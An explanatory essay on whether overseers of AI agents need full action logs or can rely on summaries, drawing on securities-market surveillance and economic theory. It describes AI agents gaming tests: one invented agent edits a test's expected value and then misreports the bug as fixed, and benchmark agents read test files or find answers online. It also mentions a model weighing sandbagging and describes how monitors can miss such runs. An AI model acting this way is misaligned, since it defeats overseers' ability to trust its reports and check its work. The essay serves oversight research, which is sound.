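# Whether AI Agent Overseers Need Raw Action Logs or Can Rely on Summaries

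## What overseers of AI agents see, and the comparison with securities markets

An AI agent is a system that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions. It may open files, run commands, search the web and write code before it reports back to whoever set the task. A run is one agent's work on one task, from the first instruction to the final report. The overseer is the person, team or institution responsible for judging whether the agent behaved acceptably. An overseer with one agent and enough time could read everything the agent did, but overseers with thousands of agents work from a written digest, a dashboard, the agent's own account, or a few runs they choose to read closely. It is an open question whether that is enough to judge an agent, or whether overseers need the raw log of its actions.

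Software now does much of the reading. A monitor is an AI model or program that reads an agent's record and flags suspicious runs for the overseer. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally. Using monitors doesn't settle whether overseers need raw logs, because somebody still has to choose what the monitors read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes monitors that review an agent's actions, its reasoning, or both. Monitors also make mistakes. If a monitor's false alarm rate, the share of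 acceptable runs it wrongly flags, is 1%, then 10,000 acceptable runs a day leave people with 100 false alarms to clear.

### One run in seven forms

In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in its invoicing program and make sure all 40 automated tests pass. The agent reads three files, runs the tests and finds that one fails. Its first fix breaks two other tests, so it undoes the change. Its second fix does nothing. It then opens the failing test and changes the expected total from 10.35 to 10.34, so the program's wrong answer counts as right. All 40 tests now pass, and the agent reports it has fixed the error.

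The full record, which researchers also call the trajectory, is everything logged in the run: instructions, reasoning text, actions, failed attempts, tool results and final report. An overseer who reads it will find the altered test and the two failures that came before it. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things that overseers can examine: a model's activations (the values it computes internally as it runs), its reasoning text, its actions, and its messages to other agents. Even a full record does not contain the activations if it comes from an ordinary log. *Rogue AI agents*, an essay on monitoring by business customers, points out that a business generally cannot see the activations of a model it rents if the developer keeps the weights private. The business has to trust the developer with that part of oversight.

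Strip out the reasoning text and what remains is the action log, a list of actions and their results. The edit to the test file is still there, sitting between a failing test run and a passing one. The reason for it is gone. Tests are sometimes wrong, and a good engineer who finds a wrong one corrects it, so the same line in the log fits both an honest correction and a cheat. (Usage varies a little: *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, counts the agent's final answer among its actions.)

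Reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what a model writes to itself while working, before it acts or answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers train current "reasoning models" to do this at length. In the invoicing run, it might contain a sentence about giving up on the fix and changing the expected total. An overseer with only the reasoning text could read that plan but couldn't confirm that the agent carried it out, because the edit and the test results are elsewhere. The text may also never reach the overseer. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report in which developers pointed out that recent versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, no longer display reasoning text as the agent works.

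A summary is any shorter account made from the full record, including counts, scores and dashboards as well as prose. A written summary of the invoicing run might read: "Investigated a rounding error, tried several fixes, updated the test file, confirmed that all 40 tests pass." Every clause is true, but the reader would have to guess that the tests pass because the test file was changed. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI agents that trade in financial markets, warns that summarising can also introduce details that are not in the log, or lose the link between a record and the decision it concerns.

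Even a small summary can hide details that an agent's users rely on. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default display to show lines such as "Read 3 files" instead of file names, developers objected that they used the names for security checks and to catch mistakes early, according to Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*. A Claude Code developer who posts as bcherny replied that the tool's verbose mode still showed the full paths. In the invoicing run, a line reading "Edited 1 file" would hide the one fact that matters, that the file was a test.

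Dashboards compress much further. The one that Anthropic offers to organisations using Claude Code shows lines of code accepted, the rate at which users accept suggestions, daily users and sessions, and contributions to shared code. Anthropic's *Claude Code Analytics API* gives a sample day for one developer: five sessions, 1,543 lines added, 892 removed, 12 commits (saved sets of changes), and 45 edits accepted against 5 rejected with the main editing tool. If the developer accepted the altered test, it would appear as one more accepted edit, and the acceptance rate would rise from 90.0% to 90.2%. A 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation adds that "lines accepted" leaves out rejected suggestions and ignores later deletions, so the figure would not change even if a colleague later removed the bad line. These numbers measure use and productivity, as Anthropic intended, but an overseer who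 has nothing else knows almost nothing about how the agent did its work.

In its final report, the agent writes, "Fixed the rounding error. All 40 tests pass." All 40 tests do pass, but the rounding error is not fixed. The agent, whose own work is being judged, leaves out the failed attempts and the edit.

The last possibility is that nobody looks at the run, which can happen when the overseer reads only a sample of runs in full. If the overseer reads one run in a hundred at random, the invoicing run has a 99% chance of going unread. The overseer may still learn from the sample how often agents tamper with tests, but not that this agent did so in this program.

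### Orders, trades and traders who know more

Securities markets have a similar gap between what participants do and what observers see. A trader sends an order, which is an instruction to buy or sell, often with a limit on the price. The order may trade at once or wait, and the trader can change or cancel it while it waits. The stream of orders, including those later cancelled, is called the order flow. When an order trades, the market publishes a trade report with the price, size and time. Orders that never trade don't appear in these reports. Net order flow is a still shorter account. It is buy volume minus sell volume over a period, with each trade counted as a buy or a sell according to which side started it. If buyers started trades in 70,000 shares and sellers in 50,000, net order flow is plus 20,000.

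Market makers are firms that stand ready to trade with anyone. One might offer to buy a share at $9.99 and sell it at $10.01, earning the two cents between. Most customers trade for ordinary reasons, such as investing savings or raising cash, but an informed trader knows something about the share's value that is not yet in its price. If such a trader learns that a bidder will offer $12 a share for the company and buys at $10.01, the market maker is $1.99 a share worse off when the news comes out. Market makers protect themselves by widening the gap between their prices, which makes trading more expensive for everyone, so they want to work out from the order flow how much informed trading is going on. The classic treatment is Albert Kyle's 1985 model of a market maker who sees only net order flow. Regulators also want to detect informed trading because some of it is illegal insider dealing,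 although much of it is based on legitimate research.

Regulators also look for manipulation, and cancelled orders are often the evidence. A spoofer enters orders without intending to trade, to give a false impression of demand, and cancels them once the price has moved. Layering is the same trick with several orders at different prices. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) describes what the agency's data can show about such schemes. Its older "blue sheet" system, through which brokers answer requests for data, covers only executed trades. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) covers the whole life of an order, including routing, changes and cancellations, and regulators use it to investigate spoofing and layering. Greater care with the trade reports would not help in these cases, because the reports never contained the cancelled orders.

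The CAT grew out of the SEC's difficulty in reconstructing the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. Nearly $1 trillion of stock market value briefly vanished that day, and the SEC needed months to establish what had happened, largely because it lacked data and tools, according to Schiffrin (2025) in *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT*, a paper for the advocacy group Better Markets. The SEC counts 154 trillion events in the CAT for 2024. It had expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. The SEC is now reviewing the system's scope, cost and privacy.

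### The comparison and its limits

The correspondence between the two fields is an analogy, and the pairs below are an inference from how the records work.

| In a securities market | In the oversight of an agent | What the pair shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order flow, with cancelled orders | Agent actions, with failed attempts | The step-by-step record |
| Trade reports | Completed-task reports | Results without the steps that led nowhere |
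| Informed trading | Undisclosed aims or errors | Something that matters to the watcher and that the watcher does not know |
| Later prices | Later outcomes | Evidence that arrives after the decision |

Outcomes can take a long time to emerge. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that independent researchers only recently discovered an attack by OpenAI agents in May on RubyGems, a service for distributing software. Investigators who start that late depend on whatever records someone kept.

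Overseeing agents differs from overseeing securities markets in several ways, some of which favour the overseer of agents. Markets have many traders, and a market maker typically sees orders without names. Even the CAT no longer has to collect customers' names. Regulators can follow one customer across brokers through a coded identifier, but must ask the brokers separately who the customer is. An agent's overseer usually knows which agent did the work and on whose instructions, and can often give a copy of the agent the same task again. This is harder with large teams of agents, but the overseer still starts from a much better position than a market maker or regulator.

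A more serious difference is that a market maker has to set a price, while an overseer has to judge a particular run. If one share in 20 goes to an informed buyer who will gain $2 on it, the market maker loses ten cents a share on average and can add ten cents to the selling price without learning which buyer it was. Knowing that one run in 20 contains a doctored test doesn't identify those runs, so it doesn't help the overseer repair the invoicing program. Evidence from markets will therefore tend to overstate how useful totals are for judging single runs. It applies better to decisions about a whole population of runs, such as how much access to give an agent, where a rate is roughly what the overseer needs.

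Markets also have no equivalent of reasoning text, since no data feed carries a trader's thinking alongside the orders, though investigators may obtain a trader's messages months later. Market evidence can therefore be relevant to the choice between action logs and summaries, but not to what reasoning text adds.

Informed traders and AI agents can also differ in motive. Researchers can assume that informed traders want profit and will hide what they know to get it, but an agent's bad run may be a plain mistake. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring should catch mistakes as well as unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Methods that look for concealment would miss a mistake the agent has not noticed, because the agent has no reason to hide what it did. Its record may accurately show its actions even though its final report is wrong.

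### Proposals to borrow market record-keeping

The idea of using market rules as a model for agents is already in circulation, mostly in the form of record-keeping. The fullest version comes from a Substack writer, ssavitt, in *The Blueprint Already Exists*, who matches four pieces of market machinery to four needs:

- The duty of brokers to seek the best available terms for customers becomes a record, made at the time, of what the agent saw, its instructions and the alternatives open to it.
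- SEC Rule 17a-4, on how brokers must preserve records, becomes storage that nobody can alter afterwards.
- The clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller, becomes a gate that blocks an action unless somebody has authorised it.
- Market surveillance becomes monitoring for behaviour outside an agent's normal range.

ssavitt calls the match between the two problems exact, which the differences above make hard to accept. The more modest point survives: a record made at the moment of decision is better evidence than a reconstruction.

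ssavitt cites FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) as regulatory support but presents its suggestions as requirements. FINRA, which supervises US brokers under the SEC, does name auditability as a risk of AI agents, because complicated multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. But it lists how to track agents' actions and decisions among the things that firms "may wish to consider", and says that monitoring of generative AI "may include storing prompt and output logs". A law firm's commentary, Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, also goes further than FINRA, advising firms to log tool calls, data fetches and "decision pathways" and to treat those logs as Rule 17a-4 records. The FINRA report does not itself create a duty to keep such logs, though one may follow from existing rules on supervision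 and record-keeping, which FINRA reminds firms apply to AI as to any other technology.

Other proposals concern agents that work in finance, where such rules already apply. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) calls for trading agents to keep traces that can be used in investigations after a trade. *Agentic Trading* would let agents condense their memories as long as each memory keeps a fixed pointer to the raw transaction log. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) warns that logging more is not sufficient. In a consumer-finance deployment, none of the agent frameworks on its own produced a record of each decision that could support the reasons a lender must give for turning someone down. The logs were good enough for debugging, but to get usable evidence the developers had to record the messages passing between agents.

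### Three views

People hold three views on how much overseers should read. Some think overseers or their monitors should read the full record, because any shorter account may omit the step that matters. Others think overseers should rely on summaries, because attention is scarce and most of a log is noise. A third group thinks overseers should store everything but read only a sample, the runs that a monitor flags, and whatever they need for a later investigation.

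Much of the disagreement is about facts. If a monitor catches as many bad runs from the action log as from the full record, reading the rest of the record is a waste of time. The risk of a misleading summary depends on whether it was written by a program that counts edits, a separate model or the agent being judged. Traders who know what surveillance covers can change how they trade, and an agent might likewise come to behave well only where the overseer looks. Reviewing the data also takes time and trained staff, even after someone has paid for it. The failings FINRA found in brokers' surveillance for manipulation included alerts that nobody reviewed on time, too few staff and too little training.

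## The case for reading the full record

The argument for reading everything starts from a theorem in statistics. In *Comparison of Experiments*, David Blackwell (1951) studied when one source of evidence is better than another for every purpose, using a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Under this definition, source A is more informative than source B if a decision-maker can achieve any result with A that they can with B, whatever actions are available and whatever losses those actions lead to. A result is a list of expected losses, one for each possible state of the world. For an overseer, the states might be a good run and a bad run, and the actions might be to accept the run or investigate it.

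The theorem ties this definition to a simpler idea, garbling. B is a garbling of A if someone who had A, and knew nothing else about the state of the world, could produce B from it, rolling dice if necessary. Write θ for the state, x for the record and s for the summary. The summary is a garbling of the record if

P(s | θ) = Σₓ g(s | x) · P(x | θ)

where g(s | x) is the chance that record x leads to summary s, and does not depend on θ. In the modern version, which appears in the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), A is more informative than B exactly when B is a garbling of A.

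The half of this result that matters most for overseers is easy to prove. If an overseer has a good rule for acting on summaries, someone with the full record can produce the summary from it, apply the same rule, and do equally well in every state. They may also find a better rule that uses the rest of the record. This holds for any count, score or written digest made from the record alone, however skilfully. Blackwell proved this half in 1951, but could prove the converse only for two states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Stein with extending the result to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and then removes that restriction.

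If neither of two summaries is a garbling of the other, meaning that neither could be produced from the other alone, each is better for some decision. A count of edited files and a prose digest could easily be such a pair. An overseer who doesn't yet know what they will have to decide therefore has a reason to want the record itself.

An overseer with the full record can't do worse than one with a summary, but may not do better, because some summaries lose nothing. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, gives the standard definition of a sufficient statistic: once you know its value, the distribution of the remaining data no longer depends on the thing you want to learn. For example, the number of heads in a series of coin flips is sufficient for learning the coin's bias, because the order of the flips adds nothing. A summary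 that was sufficient for telling good runs from bad ones would be as useful as the record for that purpose, but nobody has a list of everything in an agent's log that could bear on the question.

Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle of 1979 makes a related point about incentives. An employer sees a salesperson's sales but not their effort, and sales also depend on luck. Holmström showed that an extra signal is worth using in the pay contract whenever it carries information about effort that the sales figures don't already carry. Rival firms' sales would qualify, because they help to separate a bad year for the trade from a lazy year for the salesperson. The encyclopedia article *Blackwell's informativeness theorem* notes the link between the two results: if Blackwell's definition ranks one source of information above another, the employer can get the same work at lower cost with the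 better source. Nobody pays an AI agent, but developers reward agents in training and customers give them wider access when they do well. By extension, these decisions should also depend on how the agent worked, if that carries information that the results don't. (There are also theories in which an employer does better by observing less, and people who favour summaries draw on them.)

### A worked example

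Suppose 2% of an agent's runs are bad. In 80% of the bad runs and 1% of the good ones, the agent tries to open something it has no permission to open, and the system refuses. Ten thousand runs would divide like this:

| | Refused attempt | No refused attempt | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad runs | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Good runs | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| All runs | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

Of the 258 runs with a refused attempt, 160 are bad, so an overseer who sees such an attempt can raise the probability of a bad run from 2% to 62%. If the record contains no such attempt, the probability falls to 0.4%. A summary that reads "task completed" barely changes the probability, because both good and bad runs tend to end that way. If 95% of good runs and 97% of bad runs end that way, the summary raises the probability from 2% to 2.04%.

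The value of the full record depends on how much an uncaught bad run costs compared with an investigation. Suppose an investigation costs $50 and always fixes a bad run, while an uncaught bad run costs $1,000. With only the summary, the expected loss per run is about $20, which is less than the cost of investigating, so the overseer accepts all 10,000 runs and loses $200,000. With the record, the overseer investigates the 258 suspicious runs for $12,900 and misses 40 bad ones, which cost $40,000. The total is $52,900, a saving of $147,100, or $14.71 per run. But if an uncaught bad run cost only $60, a $50 investigation wouldn't be worthwhile even for a run with a 62% chance of being bad. The record would then be worth nothing, because the overseer would accept every run with or without it.

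In this example, a summary with a line for refused attempts would capture the whole gain. But someone has to know beforehand that refused attempts matter, and the case for the full record rests largely on things nobody thought to ask about.

### What trade reports left out

Trade reports have had gaps of this kind, which prosecutors and researchers have gone back to fill. One gap is the cancelled orders that spoofers use to move prices. Judge Ripple's appeal court opinion, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), describes one round of Coscia's trading in copper futures, which are contracts to buy or sell copper later at a price fixed now. Coscia placed a small order to sell at 32755, in the exchange's price units, which was above the market price. He then placed large orders to buy at prices from 32740 to 32750. These made demand look strong, and he sold his five contracts at 32755. He then did the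 reverse, placing an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and large orders to sell 184 at 32770 and then 32765. The price fell, he bought his five, and his program cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over about ten weeks in 2011, he repeated it tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

Trade reports for that round would show five contracts sold and five bought, one price step apart, which is not unusual. The orders reveal much more. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded, against 0.08% of his large ones. Coscia objected that high-frequency traders, who trade by computer at great speed, cancel 98% of their orders anyway, so nothing tangible distinguished him from them. The court answered that the crime is placing an order while intending to cancel it, and that his program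 pulled the large orders whenever they were at risk of trading. The program's designer also testified that Coscia wanted it to act "[l]ike a decoy". Prosecutors could hardly have made the case without the cancelled orders, but a high cancellation rate alone would have proved little. The order record had to be read alongside evidence of purpose, much as an action log that shows an altered test has to be read alongside the reasoning text.

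Some completed trades were missing too. Until December 2013 the US consolidated tape, the public feed of trade reports, omitted trades of fewer than 100 shares, known as odd lots. *What's Not There* (O'Hara, Yao and Ye, 2011) tested the usual view that odd lots came from small investors and carried little information. It used Nasdaq's own data on 120 large and small stocks for 2008 and 2009. This data matched the tape for trades of 100 shares or more but also included the odd lots, so it showed exactly what the tape lacked. The paper measured price discovery, the process by which information gets into prices, by crediting price changes to the trades that accompanied them and adding up the credits by trade size.

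The version of *What's not there* published in 2014 reports that odd lots make up 24% of trades in the median stock and 60% or more in some stocks, and contribute 35% of price discovery. (The 2011 draft gives 19% for the median stock and 30% for price discovery.) According to the draft, odd lots were only about 4% of shares traded at the end of 2009, so anyone judging by volume would have thought the omission harmless. The paper describes the result as consistent with informed traders splitting their orders to avoid detection, but the result doesn't prove this, since trading programs routinely split orders too. The missing trades also distorted measures that other researchers had built from the tape. The draft reports that about 11% of order imbalances were misclassified, though measures based on volume, such as net order flow, were less affected than those based on trade counts.

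*Price Discovery without Trading* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2019) measured how much information reaches prices through orders that don't trade immediately. It used data from a Canadian regulator that showed which orders came from high-frequency traders. Its main method, a vector autoregression, predicts each price change and order message from the ones just before it, then estimates how far an unexpected message permanently moves the price. The paper compared market orders, which trade immediately, with limit orders, which wait at a stated price, and counted changes and cancellations as limit-order activity. Limit orders from high-frequency traders contributed roughly 30% of price discovery, and those from everyone else roughly 15%. Together, that is less than half of the total but, according to the paper, more than market orders contributed. A single market order moves the price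 more than a single limit order does, but market orders are less than 5% of messages. Only 5% of limit orders ever trade, so trade reports omit most limit-order activity.

An incomplete record can mislead its reader, which is worse than being vague. The same three researchers had earlier studied high-frequency traders using only executed trades, and the traders' waiting orders appeared to have a negative effect because prices tended to move against them. With unexecuted orders included, the average effect became positive. The results differ because a limit order to buy doesn't trade if the price rises after it is placed, so the trade data contain mainly the orders that turned out badly. Both results are correct for what they measure, but someone with only the first would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what these traders' orders contribute.

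For an overseer, the relevant finding from these two studies is that steps a shorter record omits as minor or unsuccessful can carry a large share of the information. Neither study measures misconduct or secret knowledge, and Brogaard and colleagues found that public information accounts for part of the fast traders' advantage.

### What benchmark scores left out

Agents' logs also record failed attempts, retries and abandoned plans. Benchmarks, which are scored sets of test tasks, provide the best evidence of how useful these details are. A benchmark score usually summarizes a run only as pass or fail, so researchers can check the logs to see what that summary leaves out.

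*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The researchers then had language models search the logs from four of the benchmarks. In eight cases an agent had found the benchmark's answers online instead of working them out. Other agents had written made-up but plausible results into their code to get past the tests. Some, asked to book a flight, had used the wrong credit card. The paper notes that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's card details while failing. The logs also showed that one agent program for an airline customer-service benchmark included real test questions among its worked examples. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded the results.

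On two of the benchmarks, almost every run, successful or not, included at least one failed tool call. An event that common in both good and bad runs barely changes the probability in the worked example. Recovery was more informative. Runs in which the agent recovered from a failed call or a missed instruction were between 1.5 and 4 times more likely to succeed. A dashboard that counted errors would not show this, because recovery depends on the order of events.

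In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) returned to the airline benchmark with 13 models and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent got right in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a share under 2% on the faulty ones. Because they began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, they may have been less likely to notice faults that helped agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but the logs showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy roughly four times as often.

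Kirgis and colleagues also collect cases where models abandoned their plans or failed to carry them out. OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. In another test, it searched the files' metadata for a leaked solution but did not find it. Both outcomes were the same as if the model had never had the idea. An action log would contain the failed search, but only the reasoning text would show that o3 had considered underperforming.

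Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should look at how an agent succeeded, because a benchmark exists to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, and a success by shortcut may not carry over. How the agent succeeded also matters in real work, though some people's objection that only the result matters may be more tempting there, when the work is done and the customer is happy. The overseer still has to measure the result, and that measurement can be wrong. In the invoicing run, all 40 tests passed and the program still gave the wrong total.

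Kirgis and colleagues accept that better benchmarks could in theory make log reading unnecessary, but they doubt that designers can foresee every shortcut. Newer work supports their doubt. For *AgentSpy* (2026), two assessors inspected tasks in which all three of an agent's runs had passed. In six, all with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent had read the benchmark's own test files. Logs can also be wrong, because the software that writes them has bugs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports three errors in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that had itself found a lot by reading logs. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the errors from their archive of runs and published disclosures within five weeks.

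Some bad runs contain no bad action. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, studied duties that agents leave undone, which they call unfulfilled obligations. In one run, an agent added a "remember me" login to a backup program, saw the tests pass and stopped without adding the check that makes old sessions expire, so an old login would keep working past its time limit. No single line of the action log shows this omission. To find it, a reader has to know what the job required and read to the end of the log to confirm that no later step did it.

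Such omissions were more common than forbidden actions. Among runs by the model GLM-5.3 that passed their functional tests, 56.92% left a duty undone and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. A language model assigned the labels, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. The figures also don't show that finding undone duties requires reading logs, because safety tests on the finished code had already identified the unsafe runs, and the language model read the logs to explain why they were unsafe. But such tests wouldn't find, for example, a decrypted customer file that an agent forgot to delete from a server.

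### Who argues for wider access

Much of the demand for wider access comes from outside evaluators of AI systems. A METR staff member, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes preparing a report on the risk that companies lose control of their AI systems. The evaluators had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, and the answers came through lawyers and communications staff, so the evaluators could not discover "unknown unknowns". A friend of the writer compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners if they know of any unlocked doors.

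The post supports a more radical proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. A supplement to the group's AI 2040 scenario proposes "total research transparency", under which the public could see nearly all AI research, including code, experiments and logs, but not the models' weights. One of the group's arguments is that a company hoping to break the rules might outwit a small team of overstretched auditors, but can't predict what analyses the public will run. The main drawback is that secret projects could copy the published research. The group's very rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 47% if only redacted reports were published and 14% under strict secrecy. Even this proposal wouldn't require a record of everything, since it mostly covers research and many ordinary commercial runs could leave no stored log.

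Kirgis and colleagues ask for less. They want developers to release logs by default along with new models and benchmarks. To protect trade secrets and privacy, they suggest removing names and limiting access to some logs to independent evaluators. Kapoor and colleagues have published all of their own logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

### Free reading and able readers

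The weak point in the theoretical argument is its assumption that Blackwell's decision-maker can use any rule for turning observations into actions, however complicated, and apply it for free. In practice, reading costs money, which is the main concern of people who would store everything and read only part. In the worked example, the record is worth $14.71 a run, so an overseer who spends $20 reading each one would do better with "task completed".

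How well language models can read full logs is harder to measure. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model too unreliable to do a task can still judge a log of it, because looking for one kind of behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That seems right for spotting a wrong credit card or a refused attempt, but it is less convincing for spotting duties the agent left undone. Feng and colleagues gave 14 models 120 complete runs containing 339 undone duties, along with 120 runs that had none. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97% of the duties, and no model got the full list right in more than 10% of the runs that had any. On average, five of the models found 42.82% of the duties when at most four actions followed the point where the first duty arose, but 25.48% when more than sixteen did. A reading model's misses are also easy to overlook.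 Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the logs that their models had flagged, which can show how often a flag was right but not how many cases the models missed.

The theorem's proof assumes an overseer who could have produced the summary from the record, so it doesn't settle the matter for one who couldn't. Someone who would overlook a refused attempt on line 1,400 of a log may do better with a simple program's one-line count of refusals. The count is a garbling of the record but not of what that person takes in from reading it, so the theorem doesn't rank the two.

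Readers can improve with training, however. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 artificial runs with known omissions, and the share of undone duties it found rose from 15.34% to 57.52%, higher than for any of the 14 larger or more general models. Even with the complete log, it still missed more than two in five undone duties.

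## The case for relying on summaries

A summary may contain everything needed for a particular decision, even though it can't contain more than the record it came from, as Blackwell's theorem implies. People who favour summaries also argue that some harms show up only when someone condenses many runs into one account, and that an agent may behave worse if the overseer watches its every step.

The strongest versions of these arguments come from economists, who developed them in studying salespeople, executives and fund managers. AI companies mostly rely on summaries without defending the practice as a principle. Anthropic, for example, studied Claude Code use with a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Its safety staff still open the original conversations when a summary looks worrying.

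### When a total is enough

A count of mistakes can be a sufficient statistic, just as the number of heads is for coin flips. Suppose an agent gets each invoice wrong with the same unknown probability p, whatever happened on the others. Any particular sequence of ten invoices with three mistakes then has probability

p³(1 − p)⁷

This formula doesn't depend on the order of the mistakes. There are 120 ways to arrange three mistakes among ten invoices, and once an overseer knows there were three, each arrangement has a 1 in 120 chance whatever the value of p. The count is therefore sufficient for estimating p, and knowing the arrangement as well doesn't improve the estimate.

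The count stops being sufficient if p can change. Suppose the developer updated the agent after the seventh invoice, and the mistakes were in the last three. The overseer would want to know the order, because it suggests that the update broke something. But the count is three either way, so the overseer can't tell from the count alone whether p changed.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, a Nobel lecture, puts the informativeness principle into symbols. Write e for what the worker did, x for the evidence the employer already has and y for the extra evidence. The employer can ignore y if

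f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x)

Once the employer knows x, the chances of the different values of y are the same whatever the worker did. Holmström illustrates this with insurance against break-ins. Suppose precautions make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much damage the burglars do. Whether a break-in happened is then the insurer's only evidence about precautions, and a detailed list of the damage would not help it judge the customer. The best policy charges the customer a fixed amount after any break-in and covers the rest of the loss, however large.

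*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) describes a case where an employer has a full record of sales but does best to ignore their order when setting pay. In a simple version, a salesperson decides each day how hard to work, after seeing how sales have gone so far, and makes one sale or none. The employer can't see effort but does see every sale and its date, and can pay by any formula at the end. The best formula is a base payment plus a fixed bonus per sale. At $50 a day and $30 a sale, for example, 12 sales in 20 days earn $1,360, whichever days they fell on.

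The proof shows that the employer faces the same problem every day. The salesperson's attitude to risk doesn't change as earnings build up, so past sales don't affect how they weigh the next day's choices. Each day also offers the same opportunities at the same cost. The same daily contract therefore solves the problem each day, and twenty of these contracts add up to a payment that depends only on the number of sales.

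A fixed bonus per sale is also hard to game. If the employer instead paid one large bonus for reaching a monthly target, a salesperson who had already reached it, or had no hope of doing so, would gain by delaying sales until the next month. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that simple formulas do well partly because people can exploit complicated ones. *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision* (Hellwig and Schmidt, 2001) points out that most of the 1987 proofs do not involve this kind of manipulation.

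Hellwig and Schmidt also show that the best contract generally depends on how many times each kind of outcome occurred, not just on total profit. Two days with a profit of 1 each needn't earn the same pay as one day with 0 and another with 2. By analogy, their theory better supports a dashboard that counts refused attempts, failed tests and edits separately than one that combines them into a single score.

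The result depends on several conditions. *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*, by Edmans and Gabaix, lists exponential utility (a constant attitude to risk), an effort cost in money, bell-curve randomness and continuous time. In Hellwig and Schmidt's account, the available choices must also be the same in each period. The final condition in this table is an assumption of the model.

| Condition | Does an AI agent meet it? |
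| --- | --- |
| Past gains and losses don't change the agent's attitude to risk | Doubtful. An agent has no savings, but its history can affect what it does next. In the invoicing run, it altered the test only after two fixes had failed. |
| Effort costs the agent money | No. The customer pays for the computing. |
| Every period offers the same choices at the same cost | Roughly, across many similar runs of an unchanged model. Within a run, no: a deleted file limits every later step. |
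| Luck in one period is independent of luck in another, and follows a bell curve in the continuous version | Doubtful. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so one odd invoice format could spoil thousands of runs. |
| The agent can adjust its effort continuously | Roughly, since a run consists of many small steps. |
| The agent affects the outcomes but not how the employer counts them | No. An agent that edits a test changes the count. |

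Some of these failures may be harmless, since Edmans and Gabaix found simple contracts in settings that meet none of the four conditions they list. An agent's ability to change the count is much more serious. Holmström's lecture describes the same problem among people at Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling extra products to existing customers and measured them daily. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and the scandal damaged its reputation considerably.

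In Holmström's model of such cases, the measured output is x = e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is real work and e₂ is manipulation. The employer values only e₁ but can see only x, so a stronger reward for x produces more of both. Closer observation can help, but Holmström emphasizes weaker rewards for x, rules and job design more than closer observation.

Setting pay also differs from judging conduct. Holmström remarks that the employer in these models already knows how hard the worker will try, because the contract makes that the worker's best choice, so the employer has nothing left to detect. An overseer who suspects that an agent has doctored a test still has to find out whether it did, and the 1987 result gives no reason to think that totals will be enough for that.

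### Harms that no single run shows

Suppose a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same either way, and the fraud is visible only in the pattern of many clicks. A conventional monitor scores each interaction separately, and averaging those scores won't reveal the fraud if each click looks harmless.

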